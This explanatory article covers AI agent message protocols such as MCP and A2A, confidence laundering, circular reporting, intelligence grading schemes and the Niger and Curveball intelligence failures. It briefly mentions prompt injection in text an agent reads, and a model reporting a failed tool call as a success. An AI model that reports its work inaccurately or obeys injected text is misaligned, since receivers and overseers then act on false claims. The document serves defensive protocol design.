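# Message protocols for AI agents that keep provenance separate from stated confidence

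## What agents tell one another, and how a guess becomes a finding

A message protocol for AI agents is a set of rules for how AI programs pass requests and results to one another, including what a message contains and how it reaches the receiver. The protocols in wide use have no dedicated field for where a claim came from (its provenance) or for how sure its sender was. A protocol that keeps provenance separate from stated confidence gives each its own field, so that a receiver can use one without mistaking it for the other.

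An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose its next step and then takes that step itself, such as by searching the web or running code. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for verifiable messages between agents, defines an agent for its purposes as any program that calls tools and sends messages. A tool here is an outside program or data source, such as a weather service or a company's order database.

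A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents. A planning agent may delegate to a coding agent, or a research agent may give its results to a writing agent. A hand-off occurs each time one agent passes a claim or result to another. The writing agent often works from a few paragraphs of text and never sees the pages that the research agent read.

### What the current protocols carry

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), an agent calls a tool by sending the tool's name and arguments, such as the name of a weather tool and "New York". The server that runs the tool returns text, an image, sound, a link to a file or structured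 data, along with a true-or-false flag that marks failed calls. The server may also publish a schema, which describes the form the answer must take, and the receiving software can check each answer against it. This check detects a missing humidity figure but not a wrong temperature from a broken thermometer.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), content can carry a "priority" between 0 and 1 that indicates how important it is. A priority of 1 means the content is effectively required, and 0 means it is entirely optional. The field looks like a confidence score, but content with a high priority may still be false.

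MCP servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only. In a March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) described every such label as a hint that receiving software must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, had asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. The same question applies to a field for origin or certainty that the sender fills in. When the post appeared, five proposals for further labels were open, including one on trust and sensitivity. A new interest group planned to discuss whether labels belong on a tool's answers as well as on its description.

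The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers the hand-offs between agents. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which the project joined in August 2026. A2A standardises four objects:

- an agent card, a file that lists what an agent can do and how to reach it
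- a task, a unit of work with a state such as "working" or "completed"
- a message, made of text, files or structured data
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced

The agents remain opaque to each other. A client sees the other agent's card and the progress of the task, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives messages and artifacts no field for the source of a claim or for the sender's confidence in it. A message has eight fields: identifiers for the message, the conversation and the task; the sender's role (user or agent); the content; references to related tasks; and optional fields for metadata and extensions. An artifact has a similar set. The references to related tasks come closest to recording a source, but they link pieces of work and do not identify evidence.

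Developers can add what is missing. The metadata slot accepts any keys, and A2A lets anyone define an extension; *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) counts four official examples, including one named Traceability. But an addition has no effect until both sides adopt it. MCP also has a free-form slot, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that off-the-shelf clients will not read keys they don't recognize.

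The agent card does not fill the gap either. Google Cloud's developer reference *Package a2a.v1* describes a skill on the card as one that clients should be confident the agent can perform reliably. But the agent's provider publishes the card, so it is closer to a promotional claim than to a record of the agent's past performance.

Both protocols therefore leave open whether the receiver should believe the content. In Ghosh's example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, and adds that Alice approved refunds up to $200, that the refund tests passed and that the order details came from a particular web address. The receiver has only the sender's word for each statement. Any of them could be false because an attacker planted instructions in text that the sender read (a prompt injection), because the model reported a failed tool call as a success, or because another program sent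 the message in the agent's name. Secure connections and signed cards help only with the last of these, since they establish who sent the message. In the first two cases, the genuine sender transmits a false statement under its own valid signature.

### What a single confidence number hides

An obvious repair is to add one more field, a number for confidence. A small example shows why that is too little.

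A manufacturer relies on a supplier that may be running out of money. An agent that has to decide whether to keep ordering, the decider, asks three other agents whether the supplier will default, meaning fail to pay its debts. Each answers "likely", and each puts 0.7 in the new field. That 0.7 could reflect any of four things:

- Provenance is the record of where the claim came from and what happened to it on the way. Perhaps the agent read a newspaper article on Monday and shortened it.
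- Source reliability is how far the decider can trust a source, judging by its record and access and leaving the present claim aside. Perhaps this agent has been right on seven such questions out of ten.
- Information credibility is how believable this one claim is in the light of other information. The decider may hold bank records showing that the supplier paid every bill in October.
- Asserted confidence is how sure the sender says it is, in a number or in words.

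An agent's track record, the quality of its source and its stated confidence often don't match. An agent with an excellent record can pass on a wild rumour, one with a poor record can attach a genuine court filing, and either can state a confidence of 0.95 with no source.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that a single number reduces different sources of uncertainty to one degree of trust. It can show that a result is risky, but often not why or what to do next. The supplier case supports this, because a confidence of 0.7 could reflect any of three doubts, each needing a different response. If the article is doubtful, the decider needs a second source. If the agent may have misread the article, someone should read it again. If the agent was unsure which debt the question meant, someone should ask a clearer question.

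### Odds, likelihood ratios and calibration

To see how much evidence the three answers provide, suppose the decider puts the probability of default at 0.5 before asking anyone. Suppose also that each agent is right 70% of the time, meaning it answers "likely" 70% of the time when a supplier goes on to default and 30% of the time when the supplier does not.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For one answer of "likely" it is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

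odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

One report moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 0.70. If the three agents' errors are independent, the decider can multiply the odds by 7/3 three times. If all three agents restate one article that is right 70% of the time, only the first report moves the odds. Once the decider has the article's content, a faithful repetition is equally probable whether or not the supplier defaults, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

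| Answers of "likely" | Odds if independent | Probability if independent | Probability if all restate one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 49 to 9 | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 343 to 27 | 0.927 | 0.70 |

The decider sees the same three answers whether the reports share all their evidence or none of it. If it expects a default, its chance of being wrong is about 7% when the reports share no evidence and 30% when they share all of it. In many real cases the reports share part of their evidence, and the chance is somewhere between.

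The starting probability matters too. Suppose only one supplier in twenty defaults, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. A single "likely" then raises the probability to about 0.11, and three independent ones raise it to 0.40. A sender that reports 0.7 as its conclusion has combined its evidence with its own starting probability, and a receiver with a different one cannot use the figure directly. If the sender reports a likelihood ratio instead, the receiver can apply it to its own starting odds.

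An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 0.7 should be true. Calibration is valuable, and people can measure it given enough past claims with known outcomes. But it does not protect the decider here, because all three agents can be perfectly calibrated at 0.7 while copying the same article. If the decider multiplies their reports as if they were independent, it will be miscalibrated even though the agents are not, stating 0.927 for claims that come true 70% of the time.

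### Two different faults

Confidence laundering happens when a weakly supported claim comes to look well supported because agents passed it on without adding evidence. No agent has to lie for this to happen. Suppose one agent reads an article about a supplier and writes, with about 0.7 confidence, that the supplier may default. A second agent has to fill in a form with a yes-or-no field for "default expected", and enters "yes". A third reads the form and cancels the contract, although no agent has learned anything new about the supplier since the first one read the article.

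Shi and colleagues attribute the problem to the format of the hand-off. Tool calls and forms require definite values, so an agent that was nearly undecided can produce the same output as one that was almost certain. A filled-in field also looks as though somebody had validated it. They propose attaching information from the model's internal state. The strongest version passes some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works) directly to the next agent. They accept that this reduces interpretability. It also fits poorly with A2A, which lets agents from different companies work together without access to each other's internal state. Those agents, at least, need a more readable way to communicate uncertainty.

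Circular reporting is a different fault, in which one report reaches an agent by several routes and the agent mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation. It can happen with only two agents. The first reads the article, sets its confidence at 0.70 and sends its warning to the second, which puts it in a shared summary. The first agent later reads the summary, counts it as a second opinion and raises its confidence to 0.845. Repeating the exchange raises it to 0.927, the figure that three independent sources would have justified.

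AI systems can mistake repetition for corroboration. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two of the AI judges tested accepted far more lies when one report became three. Deleting reports that look alike is not enough to prevent this. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites work by Lee and Kim in which differently worded passages got past near-duplicate filters and still gave a false impression of corroboration. The decider needs independent corroboration, meaning agreement between reports whose errors do not share a cause, and the wording of the reports is a poor guide to that.

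The two faults often occur together but need separate treatment. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that, as agents summarise and recirculate reports, the agreement between reports can become more visible than their common source, and a connection that one agent merely inferred can return as a verified conclusion. In the laundering case, the decider overrates a single report because earlier agents left out the doubt, and a list of sources would not restore it. In the circular case, every agent may honestly report its confidence as 0.7, but the decider wrongly multiplies the figures as if the reports were independent. Improving the confidence field would not prevent this, because the decider needs to know that the three reports share an evidence root, the original observation or document from which later reports descend.

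Four message designs supply the missing information. A graded message carries one grade for the claim's source and another for its content, so a doubtful claim from a dependable agent is marked as both. A chained message lists everyone who handled the claim, with a reliability grade for each. A root-listed message identifies the claim's evidence roots and gives the likelihood ratio drawn from each, which would let the decider see that three answers rest on the same article and count it once. An attested message, the design Ghosh proposes, includes records written by a party other than the agent making the claim, such as a log entry from the service that fetched the article.

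## How intelligence agencies grade a source and its report separately

The graded message is the oldest of the four designs. Intelligence agencies have used it since the Second World War, when Britain's Naval Intelligence Division began marking reports with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Ewen Montagu, a wartime officer in the division, credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey. NATO later adopted the scheme, which is now called the Admiralty Code or the NATO system.

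The grades accompany raw intelligence, such as an informant's account or an intercepted signal. The officer who collects or first handles a report assigns the grades for an analyst who may never meet that officer. The source does not grade itself, unlike the three agents in the supplier example, each of which gave its own 0.7.

### The letters and the numbers

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
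|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter summarises the source's record. In the US Army's version, an A source has a history of complete reliability, a B source has mostly given valid information, and an E source has a history of invalid information. F is for a source too new to judge, so it does not mean worse than E.

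The number rates the claim against what else the grader knows. A claim that is logical and consistent with other information gets a 2, and independent confirmation raises it to a 1. A claim that other information contradicts gets a 5. A 6, like an F, means the grader could not decide.

Three reports about the supplier from the earlier example show how the two characters work together:

- B2: a trade journalist whose stories have mostly held up writes that the supplier missed a loan payment. The story fits the supplier's falling sales, but nobody else has reported it.
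- E1: a tipster with a history of inventing things reports the same missed payment, and both a court filing and the lender confirm it.
- A5: an accountant who has never been wrong reports that the supplier has plenty of cash, while bank records show a stack of unpaid bills.

In the E1 case, the tipster adds almost nothing, because the filing and the lender would establish the missed payment anyway. The A5 case is harder because the accountant may have made a first mistake or been deceived, or the bank records may be out of date. The 5 marks a conflict but doesn't show which side is wrong, and a true report that overturns the accepted view will often get a 5 when it first arrives.

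The number also depends on what the grader had on file. An officer without the bank records might have given the accountant's report a 2 instead of a 5. A reader who has those records and lowers their estimate that the report is true once for the 5 and again for the records has counted the same evidence twice.

Neither character records how sure the source was. A report can be graded B2 whether the informant swears to have seen the default notice or only thinks there may have been one. Any doubt appears, if at all, only in the wording of the report, where the next person to summarise it can drop it.

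A grade of 1 is supposed to mean that independent sources confirmed the information, but it does not identify the confirming reports. NATO's 2003 definition required only that the information come from a different source than the information already on file, so the second of three agents repeating one newspaper article could earn a 1. The US Army's manual requires independent sources, but this helps only if the grader can tell that the agents read the same article. A later reader cannot check from the grade whether the sources were independent, a weakness that mattered in the reporting on uranium from Niger before the Iraq war.

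Police forces use shorter variants, some of which record a little more about origin. Europol uses four grades for the source and four for the information. The information grade depends largely on whether the source knew the fact personally and whether other records corroborate it. British police also separate what a source knew directly from what it heard from someone else, a distinction the Admiralty numbers do not make.

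### Likelihood and confidence in US analysis

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets different rules for the finished assessments that analysts write from raw reports. These rules were partly a response to unexplained statements of confidence in some National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most formal joint assessments. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons contained such statements. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate how well analysts expressed uncertainty. In 2007 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, instructing analysts to give a level of confidence and explain the basis for it.

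ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. The text has had only technical amendments since 2015, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

Analysts must express likelihood using a fixed set of terms, each with a probability range. "Roughly even chance" covers 45 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. A parallel set, with terms such as "probable", covers the same ranges. Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood, so "We have high confidence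 that the supplier is likely to default" would break the rule.

Suppose two analysts both estimate a roughly even chance that a supplier will default. One has read the supplier's audited accounts and loan agreements and found that the outcome depends on a single contract that could go either way. The other knows only that about half of such suppliers default. They give the same likelihood, but the first has high confidence in the basis for it and the second has little. A buyer with only the second analyst's estimate should look for more information, but with the first's there may be nothing more to learn.

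ODNI uses "confidence" to mean a judgement about the evidence, which is closer to provenance and source reliability than to asserted confidence. Asserted confidence corresponds to what ODNI calls "likelihood".

However, an analyst's probability and confidence level cannot vary freely. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) criticise the advice to assign them independently, because a probability of 99% leaves too little room for error to go with low confidence. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose an analyst is unsure which probability is right, and the weighted average of the candidates is 0.99. Candidates of 0.9 or below can then carry at most a tenth of the weight, since any more would pull the average below 0.99. If the average is 0.5, the candidates can range from 0 to 1. An analyst whose only evidence is a document with a one-in-five chance of being forged should not say 99%. Stating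 confidence separately from probability is therefore most useful in the middle of the scale, and a statement of 99% with low confidence probably contains a mistake.

Under Directive 203, analysts should also identify the sources behind a judgement and describe what affects their quality, following the companion Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. This description, which ODNI calls a source descriptor, can cover the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary planted it. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the sources together and explains which matter most to the main judgements. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community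 Directives*.

A descriptor can give more detail than a letter grade. For example, "Has direct access to the accounts but is in a legal dispute with the owner" gives two facts that a C would merge. But ODNI's list of factors in Directive 203 does not include whether two sources got their information from the same place, so an analyst could cover every listed factor for three sources and still leave out that all three had read the same article.

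Analysts must also distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. An analyst who infers from unpaid bills that the supplier has run out of cash should present that as an inference. This rule is directly relevant to confidence laundering.

### Whether officers grade the two separately

The Admiralty system depends on officers judging the source and the information independently. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace published the results of the earliest test, which used records from a US Army field exercise. Samet (1975) summarises them in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6) made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone accounted for about three quarters.

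If almost every letter comes with its matching number, the number adds little information. This pattern doesn't prove that officers were careless, because reliable sources ought to produce more true reports, and even a grader who checked every claim against other evidence would often pair a good letter with a good number. The number becomes a problem when a grader sees the B and writes down a 2 without checking. Kelly and colleagues cite work from 1978 by Miron, Patten and Halpin suggesting that graders do use the source's reliability as a cue to the claim's credibility, and not the other way round. B2 is also so common that it looks more like a default answer than a series of separate judgements. The summary figures can't settle whether it is, but an experiment that hid the letter from the person choosing the number could.

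Baker and Mace then compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with their school's official answers. The officers differed from these on about one in seven source grades, but on about half of the information grades. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions did not improve their grading.

Samet tested the assumption of independence more directly, with 37 Army captains who had nearly finished a career course in military intelligence. Twenty-one of them had used the scales before. The captains completed the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded 12 other officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results describe people who could follow the tasks.

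In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of the two grades. Given a source rated B, for example, they estimated the probability that the missing number was a 4. Ten of the 37 treated the scales as independent and gave each of the six numbers the same probability. The other 27 thought the matching grade was most likely and gave lower probabilities to grades further from it. When asked directly whether they could make the two judgements independently, 24 said no.

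Those 27 captains also treated "unknown" as bad. For a source rated F, their answers, which Samet rescaled to add up to 100%, gave the missing number a 9% chance of being a 1 and a 21% chance of being a 5. Under the scale's definitions, a source's lack of a track record should not suggest that its information is false. This matters for any system in which new sources appear often, because a grade meant to record missing history can end up penalizing them.

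Samet concluded that the assumption fails logically as well as in practice. When nothing else is known, the best estimate of a report's truth is its source's reliability. That argument is sound, but it applies to the final estimate. One person can still examine the source's record while another checks how well the claim fits other evidence, and a reader who receives both results can decide how to combine them.

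### How readers combine the two characters

An analyst who receives a report graded A5 has to decide how strongly to believe it. The Admiralty Code has no formula for this, so the experiments show how people decide without one.

Samet's captains relied mostly on the number. In each of 100 problems, they read that one of two camps would be attacked and chose the more likely target using only the grades of two reports. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as A3 and C1. The captains followed the better number in 72% of choices in the first session and 78% in the second. Samet had told them to assume that the grades were correct, which may have strengthened this preference, since the source matters less once a reader accepts that a report has been confirmed.

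The captains also gave a probability that a report was true for each grade alone and for each pair. A drop of one step in the number lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of two steps in the letter. Their average answers make it possible to compare some rules for combining the grades:

| Pair | Captains' average | Number alone | Average weighted 3 to 1 towards the number | Odds multiplied |
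|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| A5 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| E1 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The last three columns are calculations from Samet's averages for the single grades. Multiplying the odds would be right if the letter and the number were independent pieces of evidence and the starting odds were even. For B2 it gives 0.73/0.27 × 0.79/0.21, or odds of about 10 to 1. Using the number alone would be right if the grader had already accounted for the source when choosing it. The captains' answers are closest to a weighted average, which doesn't follow from either assumption. For A5, the answer ranges from 0.21 to 0.62 depending on the rule, so a reader could reasonably treat the same report as probably false or as more likely true than not.

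More recent work has found that the number dominates people's judgments less. Kelly and colleagues recruited 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grade pairs, such as A1, A5 and E1, without a report. They rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each pair would be, and how likely they would be to use it, on scales from 0 to 100.

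Better grades on either scale raised every rating. When the researchers compared pairs with the two grades swapped, such as A5 and E1, the scales mostly carried about equal weight. Analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5, but showed no such preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3, and non-experts showed none in any of the three comparisons. For trustworthiness, however, analysts gave higher ratings to the information with the better source in all three comparisons, and non-experts did so in two. Although the question was about the information, the word "trustworthy" seems to have drawn attention to the source.

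Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains favoured the number because they had a plausible message about an attack to consider, whereas participants in the Kelly study saw only the codes. Samet also asked a different question, which was how likely an event was. The weight that readers give a letter seems to depend on their task, and a sender cannot control that.

Kelly and colleagues also describe how Samet's 1975 work compared participants' choices between reports with the probabilities they gave those reports. A person who picks the A3 report over the C1 report should also give A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases the answers were inconsistent or tied, and most participants were inconsistent at least some of the time.

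Studies disagree on whether analysts judge conflicting grades less consistently than matching ones. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) asked analysts to judge the accuracy of the same grade pairs twice, and found that answers were more stable for matching pairs, such as A1 and E5, than for conflicting ones, such as A5 and E1. An early preprint by Kelly and colleagues reported the same pattern in the larger samples, but the published version does not support it. Matching pairs tend to get answers near the ends of the scale, where the original measure of error came out lower. With a measure that slightly penalises extreme answers, analysts were least consistent on matching pairs and most consistent on moderately conflicting ones, such as A3 or C1.

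Kelly and colleagues then applied the new measure to the 2023 data, which came from 57 analysts in two small experiments. The average error was 0.20 for moderately conflicting pairs, 0.23 for strongly conflicting ones and 0.30 for matching ones. They also compared C3, a matching pair in the middle of both scales, with the strongly conflicting pairs, because all of these should get middling answers. C3 had significantly less error than E1, but its advantage over A5 could have been chance. It is therefore still unclear whether conflicting grades confuse readers, and the answer so far has depended on how researchers measure error.

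Another difficulty is that a source's grade can change after an analyst has formed a view. In two experiments on this, analysts seemed less likely to revise their judgement substantially when they had a lot of information to work through. The amount of information may not fully explain the difference, because the experiment with more sources also used a five-point reliability scale, while the smaller one used only two values.

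### What to put in place of the scales

In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue that current methods hide the subjective judgment involved in evaluating information, when they should guide that judgment. If an officer grades an informant's reliability as C on a hunch, the grade still looks like the result of a procedure.

The definitions leave much to the grader's judgment. In the US Army's version, C and D sources have both provided valid information in the past, and they differ in whether the grader has "doubts" or "significant doubts". A report on a subject that nobody has covered before could get a 4 under the Army's wording or a 6 under NATO's older one. Samet's captains gave "fairly reliable" probabilities from 0.40 to 0.80, so one captain's "fairly reliable" was higher than the group's average of 0.73 for "usually reliable".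 Readers cannot recover a probability from any of the code's 36 cells without knowing who assigned the grades, so the code is less precise than it looks. It also doesn't specify what to do when the two grades conflict.

Irwin and Mandel would replace the all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context, including a list of questions for analysts to ask when they evaluate information. Such guidelines handle unusual cases better. Whether an informant was in the room matters for a report of a conversation, while age and resolution matter more for a satellite image. But reports become harder to compare. If each office asks its own questions, a reader who receives a thousand reports cannot sort them quickly, and software cannot easily check whether an answer is complete.

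Others would keep a fixed form but change what goes in it. Samet proposed a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's reliability. Agencies would still record each source's past performance, perhaps separately for different kinds of information, and use it mainly to manage collection. A number reduces arguments about what "possibly true" means, and it works across languages and in computer models. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured moving to a single scale. But a single number would again hide whether the doubt lay in the source or in the story, as in the supplier example. Samet also acknowledged that people might assign poorly calibrated numbers, and suggested training them with feedback.

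Benjamin Icard keeps both dimensions and adds the missing rule for combining them. His formal procedure starts with the message's credibility and then updates it using the source's reliability. He chose this order because it matches how officers behaved in the studies by Baker and Samet. That should make the rule easy to adopt, but it does not show that the rule is accurate, because the officers may have weighted the grades badly. Icard has also proposed a smaller grid that classes sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest and content as true, indeterminate or false, and describes each of the nine combinations in words. Kelly and colleagues suggest comparing this grid with the Admiralty Code in future experiments.

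More graders would help whichever form an agency chose. Mandel and Irwin suggest pooling evaluations from several people. In a related task, trained raters who scored intelligence products for quality agreed poorly as individuals, but their combined ratings had good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters. Pooling removes errors that differ from person to person, but it would not remove a habit that the graders share, such as choosing the number to match the letter.

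There is still a reasonable case for a crude common scale. Samet's captains disagreed about what the grades meant in absolute terms but largely agreed about their order. Across the 666 pairs of captains, the correlation between their rankings of the 25 grade combinations averaged 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An earlier study by Meeland and Rhyne (1967) also found very high agreement about relative confidence between collectors, analysts and users of intelligence. Analysts and non-experts in the 2025 study responded in broadly similar ways, which suggests that the basic order of the grades takes little training to understand.

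Readers who agree on how the grades rank can use them for some decisions. A reader with limited time can open the B2 reports before the D4 ones, or refuse to act on anything below C3 without a second source. But Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio for each report, which a ranking doesn't provide. Two readers can agree that B2 outranks C3 and still draw very different conclusions from three B2 reports. The grades also don't show whether all three came from a single original report.

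## How one report came to look like several: three intelligence failures

Official inquiries have documented three cases in which readers lost track of where a claim came from. Before the Iraq war, one set of forged documents about uranium from Niger reached several intelligence services. US analysts based a judgement about Iraqi biological weapons almost entirely on a man code-named Curveball, whom US officers could not question. In its 2016 application to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, the FBI cited both reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and a news article that drew on Steele.

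### The Niger documents

On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a report that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The information came from a foreign intelligence service, which also supplied the material for two more reports in February and March 2002. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the CIA had text but no documents at this stage. The February report contained the supposed "verbatim text" of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons a year. The foreign service did not reveal how it had obtained the agreement, and in 2004 the CIA still did not know.

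None of the three reports named the foreign service, so readers could not tell from the reports alone that all three came from the same one. CIA analysts made this clear at first. In October 2001 they wrote that no other source corroborated the agreement, and in February 2002 they told Vice President Dick Cheney that the information came only from a foreign service. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, published an article on the February report without assessing its credibility.

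The detail in the February report impressed analysts at both agencies. They should have given this detail little weight, since a forger can invent names and dates. The State Department's intelligence bureau remained sceptical because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium mines.

The CIA then sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no contract with Iraq. He also said that he had met an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the matter drop. Most analysts thought this made the earlier reports more credible. Wilson's information had a separate origin, but it supported a different claim, that Iraq may have been interested in uranium in 1999. It gave very little reason to believe that the two countries signed a contract in 2000.

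An Italian journalist gave copies of the documents themselves to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. A State Department analyst became suspicious almost immediately because one of the accompanying papers described an implausible military campaign involving both Iraq and Iran and had the same stamp as the uranium papers. He offered copies to other agencies, and a CIA representative apparently took a set that ended up in a vault. The CIA's analysts did not ask for the documents because they believed they already had the exact text, and they did not obtain copies until January 2003.

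The text could not show them the faulty letterhead and forged signatures, but it did contain a wrong date. The *Case Study* on Iraq in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, notes that the forged papers mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The Senate committee found the same mistake in the CIA's reporting, so anyone comparing the two would have had good evidence that one came from the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which received the documents in February 2003, told the United States on 3 March that they were forgeries.

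Meanwhile, the claim had gained what looked like independent support. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it was true. On 4 March 2003 the US government learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents. This circular reporting was hard to detect from Washington because the French official had passed on a conclusion without its source. The French assessment added no weight to the CIA's reports, and the exposure of the forgery undermined both.

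In at least one case, the CIA did try to check whether information was independent. In February 2003, it asked a foreign service with information about a 1999 uranium deal to confirm that the information had not come from another service. The service replied that it was of "national origin", but the CIA had only the service's word for this.

The doubts also became separated from the claim. Staff had rearranged the text of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, so the State Department's dissent appeared about 60 pages away from the passage on uranium. That same month, the CIA persuaded the White House to drop the claim from a speech, calling the evidence weak. But in January 2003, President George W. Bush used it in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government. A CIA official and a White House official had agreed to cite Britain because its paper was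 already public. Both told the Senate committee they had not discussed whether the information was credible. The new attribution made it sound as if a second government had made the discovery.

Britain may have had other grounds for its claim. The Butler Review, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), defended it in conclusions partly reprinted by the blog Power Line. The review said that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and that Britain had intelligence from several different sources that they went to acquire uranium. It found this credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. It also noted that Britain had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any. Prime Minister Tony Blair similarly said that the evidence came from "separate intelligence", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

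The review's other argument is weaker. The Washington Times (2004) reported the review's reasoning that the forgery did not undermine the British assessment because Britain did not have the forged documents at the time. But the CIA did not have the documents either when it circulated its three reports, yet those reports depended on them. The better argument is that Britain had several sources, but outsiders cannot check whether they were independent. In November 2003 the Foreign Office said that Britain had not shared the intelligence with the CIA. The website of Lynne Jones, a Labour MP, quotes the IAEA as writing in May 2004 that it had received no information that appeared to be based on anything other than the forged documents.

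After the war, the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for banned weapons and found no evidence that the country had sought uranium abroad after 1991, according to *The search for WMD*, a section of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry. The public evidence therefore does not confirm the British claim, though the forgery does not refute it.

The Senate committee's account of the three CIA reports mentions no letter-and-number grade, although officials judged both the source and the information. The foreign service said its source was reliable, while the State Department thought the story implausible. The CIA graded Wilson's report "good" on a five-step scale from unsatisfactory to outstanding, but this measured how much the report added to what the agency knew. A full Admiralty grade would probably not have revealed the forgery. The letter would have described the foreign service or its contact rather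 than the forger, and a grader who knew of the French assessment might have raised the number to 1, the highest credibility rating.

### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile plants. Germany's foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let US officers do the same, saying he would not speak to Americans. It passed its notes to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the DIA that collects information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 reports from him.

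Each organisation left an essential check to another. Defense HUMINT officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that validating the source was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether the source's story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had really worked where he claimed. In the October 2002 estimate, they described him as a defector whom the intelligence community deemed "credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but the commission pointed out that an ordinary reader would take the word as a judgement of the man.

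The estimate attributed the finding on mobile plants to multiple sources. The commission's account shows how unequal they were:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA recalled them in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He retracted his statement in October 2003, but nobody recalled the report |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall the report |
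| A fourth source | 1 | The commission called the source problematic |

The main failure was relying on one unvetted source. There is no sign that the other three simply repeated Curveball, and CIA investigators found no connection between him and the INC. The four sources could still have been wrong for the same reason. Two of them were asylum seekers, and the CIA later suspected that Curveball had invented his story to gain permanent asylum. If several people have the same reason to tell interviewers a dramatic story, their agreement is weak evidence even when none of them has heard the others. A list of evidence roots would show four separate origins but not a shared motive.

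Repetition also made the evidence look stronger. The commission observed that frequent items on one topic in the President's Daily Brief, a short intelligence summary, seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from one source. A hundred reports from Curveball could have the same effect on anyone who did not know they all came from him.

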